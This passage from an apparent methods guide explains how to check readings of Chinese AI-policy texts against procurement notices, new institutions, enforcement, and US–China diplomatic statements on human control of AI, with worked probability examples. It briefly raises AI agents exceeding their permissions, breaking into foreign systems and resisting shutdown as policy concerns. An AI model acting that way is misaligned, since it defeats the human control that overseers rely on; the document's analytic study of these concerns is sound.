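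6. Has the reader looked in the right place? Weng complains that existing research treats AI as an ordinary social risk. This is some evidence that most Chinese authors in his field do so, although doctoral students have every reason to describe earlier work as inadequate. Ding's own experience is a better warning. CAICT's first safety benchmark, from April 2024, asked about a model's appetite for power and hostility to humanity, while an update in May 2025 reported only on hallucinations, or invented answers. Ding concluded that the benchmark had shrunk. He later found the tests of coding models and wrote that he had been wrong. CAICT's January 2026 report lists five areas in the benchmark's new version, and one of them is frontier risks.

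## Checking a reading against other evidence and reporting it

A reader can translate a text well, rank it correctly and still be wrong about what the institution behind it will do. The best check is an action by the institution that would be unlikely if the reading were wrong. On AI, outsiders can look at what the armed forces try to buy, which bodies the state sets up, which rules it enforces and what it agrees with other governments. Most of this evidence also reaches outsiders as text, so they still have to ask who wrote it and for whom.

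### What the armed forces ask to buy

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a CSET study, analysed more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. These notices describe what the PLA wants to buy and invite companies to bid. The researchers used keywords and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to pick out the AI-related requests from a larger set of procurement documents, and used the model to translate them. They then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese, and concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

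The PLA asked for software to predict political events from news and social media, and for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over more than 200 miles. In other notices, it asked for ways to detect American ships and submarines, recognise people by their gait, and make and spot deepfakes. Most budgets were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. The researchers infer that the PLA is experimenting widely and doesn't expect every project to work. They found no request for a major weapons system.

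Procurement is a good test of whether a complaint in a journal matters to the people who decide spending. The articles Bresnick collected from 2020 to 2022 described Chinese underwater sensors as too weak, and in the next two years the PLA published requests for undersea sensing. These requests make the complaint more credible, though successful lobbying by sensor makers would have led to the same requests. Bresnick also worked on both the study of the articles and the study of the requests, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams.

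Reports from army units offer another check. Allen's *China's Army in 2025* introduces a collection of nearly 800 official and quasi-official articles on China's ground forces. The summary was written with AI assistance and vetted by Allen. One entry describes a brigade that extended command training below battalion level because its junior commanders had a poor grasp of combined-arms tactics. That fits CSET's view that the PLA wants decision-support software partly to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. The entry is a useful second source because it had nothing to do with selling software.

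Such articles usually describe a problem, an investigation, a remedy and a success. Allen advises searching for "problem" and "issue", which occur 300 and 194 times in the collection, because the success is often the least informative part. The 186 English articles run to about 180 pages and mostly show equipment and exercises, while the 600 Chinese ones fill more than 2,400 pages, including machine translations, and discuss training and personnel. Someone who read only the English articles would get the impression that the army has few problems. Even the Chinese articles are a selection, and Allen warns against treating silence about a unit or a capability as evidence that it doesn't exist.

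Procurement notices record what buyers wanted, and CSET can't tell whether companies delivered anything that worked or whether units adopted it. The dataset excludes classified projects, so it probably overrepresents technology that civilian companies can supply. "AI-related" is also a broad label that includes virtual reality, data collection and smart manufacturing, so describing the dataset as "9,000 military AI systems" would be a serious exaggeration. The researchers did not count notices by purpose because many lacked detail or covered several tasks, so the study can't be used to estimate what share of Chinese military AI is for targeting.

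The quotations are also hard to check. The notices are no longer online, and CSET omits references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, although it invites readers to ask about sources.

The procurement notices are ambiguous evidence about loss of control. A commander might order a decision-support system because he trusts AI, or because he wants to find out cheaply whether he can trust it. More useful evidence would be a requirement that an operator can override the system, followed by the buyer rejecting a product without that function.

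### What a new body can do

Foreign analysts should look at a new organisation's powers before treating it as proof of concern. They often treat it as proof because setting up an organisation takes more effort than adding a paragraph to a plan. The China AI Safety and Development Association, for example, launched in February 2025 alongside the international AI summit in Paris. It is a network that links existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and CAICT, rather than a new government agency.

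The network can bring experts together, talk to foreign institutes and pass advice to officials its members already know. It has no evident power to demand access to a company's model or stop a release. Those decisions are a matter for regulators such as the Cyberspace Administration.

The association's existence confirms that the state was willing to let well-placed experts represent China on AI safety abroad. It is weaker evidence of concern at home, because a government that only wanted a seat in international meetings would also have had reason to allow it. Readers can use later events to test Singer's view that the association was gaining influence and ChinaTalk's view that it was mostly a place to talk to foreigners. A published budget, its own staff or a task assigned to it by ministry rule would support Singer's view. Another joint statement with foreign scientists would fit either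 view.

Analysts can also give the network credit for work its members would have done anyway. CAICT, for example, had its own programme for testing models. If an analyst counts the association, a CAICT test and a Tsinghua paper as three signs of growing concern, the test and the paper may just be routine work.

### Whether officials enforce the rules

A binding rule is better evidence of what guides policy, but only if it has taken effect and someone enforces it. An analyst should look for its effective date, the regulator in charge, the penalty, and then enforcement cases.

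Some evidence of enforcement is easy to find. In July and September 2026 Yicai, a Chinese financial news service, listed reports that Beijing and Shanghai had each added two generative AI services to those that had completed the required filing (备案). These reports confirm that the procedure is operating, but they cover only services that passed, so they don't show how many applicants gave up or had to change their products, or why. Political content is a more likely reason than loss of control, because it comes first in TC260's list of risks.

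Penalties also need careful reading. The Cyberspace Administration's fine against CNKI showed that the agency would punish a well-known company, but the case had nothing to do with dangerous AI. Court cases are an incomplete guide because the public database of decisions has gaps, and disputes over AI may be among the missing cases.

Companies' complaints can be more revealing, because companies seldom worry about rules they expect regulators to ignore. Sacks, for example, encountered anxiety among companies about the companion-chatbot rules. An analyst who can't travel can look for changes in products, terms of service and job advertisements for compliance staff, though a company may be responding to its customers rather than its regulator.

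China has begun to draft a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. It deserves attention because it might require tests of whether an agent exceeds its permissions. It is not binding until the standards authorities approve it, so reports should call it a draft.

### What the US–China channel confirms

Diplomatic statements are the most quotable evidence, but some of the least precise. On 24 September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that He Lifeng, a vice premier, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had held the two countries' first dialogue on AI during trade talks in New York. Xi met Trump in Washington the same day. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) then reported that the two countries had agreed to establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November.

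The White House used another name for the channel, announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* found the two sides' descriptions otherwise similar. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use "SI", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese foreign ministry kept using "AI". Because both governments described the channel separately, an analyst can report that they agreed to set it up.

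The channel is much weaker evidence that China's leaders fear AI escaping human control. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked who would sit at each end and what would count as an "incident". He suggested a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. A government could want a telephone line for any of these without having an opinion on superintelligence. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, raised another case, in which AI agents break into sensitive systems in the other country and neither government can show that it didn't order an attack. His concern is that the two governments would misunderstand each other, and the agents' behaviour is only the trigger.

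The setting of the talks also matters, because a vice premier and a treasury secretary discussed AI as part of trade negotiations, where either side may trade a concession on one subject for something else. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round would be on 27 November, again under the trade talks. This report is evidence that a round was planned. Before writing that the channel works, an analyst would need both governments' accounts of a meeting or, better, a case in which someone used the channel.

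### A claim that only one side made

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He called this one of the major achievements of Trump's trip. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, has a firm headline but also reports that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

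Xinhua's Chinese readout of the meeting has one sentence on AI from Xi, in which he called on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI's anquan risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). It doesn't mention the armed forces. Bessent could still be right, because readouts leave a great deal out and Xi may well have agreed in the room. But Bessent had an achievement to present, and may have made a general remark sound more specific than it was. Trump's account was vague. He told NBC that he and Xi thought guardrails were good, at least minimal ones, and that they hadn't gone into definitions, according to a Reuters report carried by HuffPost Greece. It is accurate to write that Bessent said Xi agreed, but the evidence doesn't yet support writing that China agreed.

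*Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), from the Indian news site Rediff, puts Bessent's claim first and Xinhua's sentence below it, under a headline that attributes the agreement to both leaders. A hurried reader would take the Chinese sentence as confirmation of Bessent's claim.

Comparing the Chinese readouts is more useful. In September, according to Xinhua, Xi wanted the two countries to stop people from misusing AI (滥用恶用) and to maintain human control (管控) over it. AI had its own paragraph. In November he used the firmer phrase "always under human control", but it came at the end of a long paragraph on Taiwan, trade, drugs, deportations and telephone fraud. The November wording was close to that of Xi's 2023 initiative, and AI took up less space than in September, so an analyst who compared only the phrases might see more alarm about AI than the readouts support.

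The same readout can mislead keyword searches. In its report of Trump's remarks, Xinhua lists farm products, energy and 超级智能 ("superintelligence") as fields for cooperation. Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. A count of 超级智能 in Chinese official texts from late 2026 will therefore show a rise that comes from Trump's wording, not from greater official interest in superintelligence.

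### One question from start to finish

The table applies the methods to the questions of whether Chinese security scholars treat loss of control over AI as a national security risk and whether China's leaders share the concern. It is only a demonstration, because it uses documents introduced in earlier sections rather than a systematic sample.

| Step | What the documents show | What a reader may conclude |
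|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Weng Chunlu of the Central Party School proposes planning for an AI "Chernobyl". Yang Qingfeng's group at Fudan writes on risk in an age of superintelligence. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, defines shikong. All three came to notice because of their subject. | Some scholars discuss the danger. Their share is unknown. |
| Translation | Li's definition covers malfunctions as well as people losing control. Framework 2.0 also uses shikong for the spread of weapons knowledge. | Only passages on people losing control of AI count. |
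| Ranking | The scholars commit only themselves. Framework 3.0 is the work of a technical committee. Xi referred to shikong as a risk of AI in July 2026 and to human control in November. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, left it out of his six headings. | The top leader has named the risk in public. The security minister gave other risks priority. |
| Influence | An expert committee under the science ministry called for human control in 2021, two years before Xi's initiative. Weng and Yang published in 2025 and 2026. Xi's "inherent and secondary" risks match the terms in TC260's frameworks. | Technical and ethics bodies are likelier sources of the leaders' wording than these scholars. |
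| Interpretation | "Always under human control" is routine. Framework 3.0 spends about nine pages on agents and makes development the first priority. | Concern about disobedient agents is well supported. Fear of AI taking power is not. |
| Conduct | Officials are drafting a mandatory standard for agents. The incident channel has no published definition of an incident. The PLA's requests fit more than one reading. | Officials have begun to act, mostly on agents. |

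The answer to the first half of the question depends on who counts as a security scholar. The most prominent Chinese scientists to warn of catastrophe, Andrew Yao and Gao Wen, are computer scientists, so quoting them does not show what security scholars think. The best evidence comes from people such as Weng, who writes about how the state should prepare for disaster. It also matters whether an author calls loss of control a threat to national security or to humanity. Framework 3.0 mentions both national security and human survival among the things a risk may harm, so its drafters evidently saw no conflict between them.

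A systematic sample from CNKI would improve this part of the answer most. If only a tiny share of articles asserted the danger, "some scholars" would still be true but misleading.

Chen's article, which leaves runaway AI off its list of six, is the main evidence against a shared concern about it among the leaders. The omission matters because Chen is the minister whose work is closest to national security, and he wrote in his own name two months after Xi's speech in Shanghai. But his ministry deals with spies and threats to the regime, and he may have left runaway AI to the cyberspace regulator, which published Framework 3.0 in the same month. The two texts together suggest this division of labour, but a single omission can't prove it.

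Some Chinese security scholars treat loss of control of AI as a national danger, but nobody knows how many. Xi has adopted the demand for human control and named loss of control as a risk, and regulators are turning part of this into requirements for companies that make AI agents. There is little evidence that China's leaders expect AI to seize power or would give up much economic growth to prevent it.

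### Adding evidence without counting it twice

In the earlier invented example, an analyst initially put the chance that China's leaders take the risk of losing control of AI seriously at 30%, then raised it to about 33% after a routine warning. Suppose the government now issues a mandatory rule on testing AI systems for behaviour outside human control. The analyst judges that such a rule has a 40% chance of appearing if leaders are serious and a 10% chance if they aren't, which makes it four times as likely if they are serious.

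Out of 1,000 such situations, leaders are serious in 330, and the rule appears in 132 of those. They are not serious in the other 670, and the rule appears in 67 of those. The rule therefore appears in 199 situations, and leaders are serious in 132 of them, or about 66%. Seeing the rule raises the analyst's estimate that leaders are serious by 33 percentage points, compared with about three for the warning. A rule on political content would barely change the estimate, since the government would issue one whether or not its leaders worried about losing control of AI.

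This calculation assumes that, once we know whether leaders are serious, the earlier text does not make the rule any likelier. That assumption can easily be wrong, because officials who find a warning in a plan may write a rule as part of their job of carrying out plans, whether or not their superiors are concerned. If this raised the chance of the rule from 10% to 25% when leaders are unconcerned, the rule would appear in about 168 of those 670 situations, and our belief that leaders are serious would rise only to 44%.

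Double counting is an extreme case of the same mistake. Xi's sentence of 19 November was in Xinhua's readout, which the website of China's *Science and Technology Daily* reprinted. The Guardian cited the state media's account, and HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* cited The Guardian. Veja in Brazil and Rediff in India took it from Xinhua. An analyst who searches in several languages can therefore collect six documents that all come from one readout.

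Suppose the sentence was twice as likely if the leaders were serious as if they were not, which is generous for a stock phrase. Counting it once would raise the 33% to about 50%, but counting it six times, because foreign editors found the story interesting enough to repeat, would raise it to about 97%.

Copies in newspapers are fairly easy to recognise. Chinese documents that repeat a leader's speech are harder to recognise because each has its own author, date and official stamp. The preface to Framework 3.0 refers to four questions that probably come from Xi's speech in Shanghai. The framework is new evidence that regulators are acting on the speech, but the preface adds nothing about what Xi himself thinks. If a document would not have appeared in the same form without an earlier one, the analyst should count the two once in the calculation and list the later one as evidence of how far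 the message has spread.

Messingschlager recommends cross-checking but warns that it takes time and knowledge of languages, and that combining sources can identify a person whom each source alone would have protected. For that reason, an analyst who has an anonymous interview and a public conference list may have to leave one out.

### Writing up the result

A report should show how much of a conclusion comes from the documents and how much from the analyst. It should print the decisive words in Chinese beside the translation so that readers can challenge the translation. It should also give each speaker's name, rank and outlet. Describing Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, as "a Party expert" makes him sound like an official.

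Findings and inferences belong in separate sentences with different verbs, such as "Xi called for" for a finding and "this suggests" for an inference. A confidence level should come with a reason, such as "moderate confidence, because the standard is still a draft". "Likely" on its own can mean 55% to one reader and 90% to another. It also helps to name the evidence that would change the conclusion.

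The following invented paragraph breaks most of these rules:

> Beijing now fears rogue AI. Chinese security experts warn of an AI "Chernobyl", and Xi has agreed with Trump that humans must always control military AI, as media in India, Brazil and Romania confirm. China has set up an AI safety institute to deal with the threat, and its army is already buying 9,000 AI systems.

Each sentence comes from a real source, but the paragraph uses "Beijing" for several speakers of very different rank and presents one doctoral student as a group of experts. Only Bessent gave an account of an agreement on military AI. The foreign media reports don't confirm his account, because Veja and HotNews.ro repeated Xi's general sentence and Rediff set it beside Bessent's claim. The "institute" is a network of existing institutions, and the 9,000 are notices, many of them about data or equipment. The paragraph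 also doesn't show how sure its author is.

A better version of the same paragraph would be:

Some Chinese security scholars treat AI escaping human control as a danger the state should prepare for. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, argued in 2025 for planning against an AI "Chernobyl". It is not known how common this view is. On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, told Donald Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下), according to Xinhua's readout. Xi had made the same demand in his 2023 initiative, so the statement confirms an existing position. Officials are also drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. This suggests that regulators take disobedient agents seriously (moderate confidence, because the standard is unfinished). It does not show that leaders expect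 AI to seize power (low confidence either way, because outsiders cannot see private discussions). If the final standard requires tests of whether systems resist shutdown, that would strengthen the case that the concern is more widely shared.

A report should end with what Messingschlager calls an "access-and-constraint statement". He proposes it as a short, regular feature of research on China, like the data availability statements in other fields. In it, researchers explain which kinds of access they had, which were closed, and how this affected the evidence. The constraints might include a closed archive, an unreliable database, remote interviews, or quotations withheld for someone's safety. The statement shouldn't disclose everything, since a full account could expose the people who helped.

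For the worked reading, it might run:

This reading uses published Chinese and English texts available up to late November 2026. Translators, journalists and earlier analysts had already selected most of them, and nobody searched CNKI systematically, so the reading can't show how common any view is. It involved no interviews and had no access to internal reports to officials or restricted military journals. CSET's quotations from procurement notices can't be checked because the notices are no longer online. Neither government has published a text of any understanding on military AI.

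Such a statement lets a later researcher tell whether an earlier analyst searched a source and found nothing or couldn't get access to it. If she gets into a journal that the first analyst couldn't open and finds no articles on loss of control, she has learned something new. Messingschlager also hopes that the practice will make arguments about bias less personal. People suspect scholars with access to China of having been co-opted, and scholars without it of being ideological. If scholars state what they could and couldn't see, critics have something more specific to examine.
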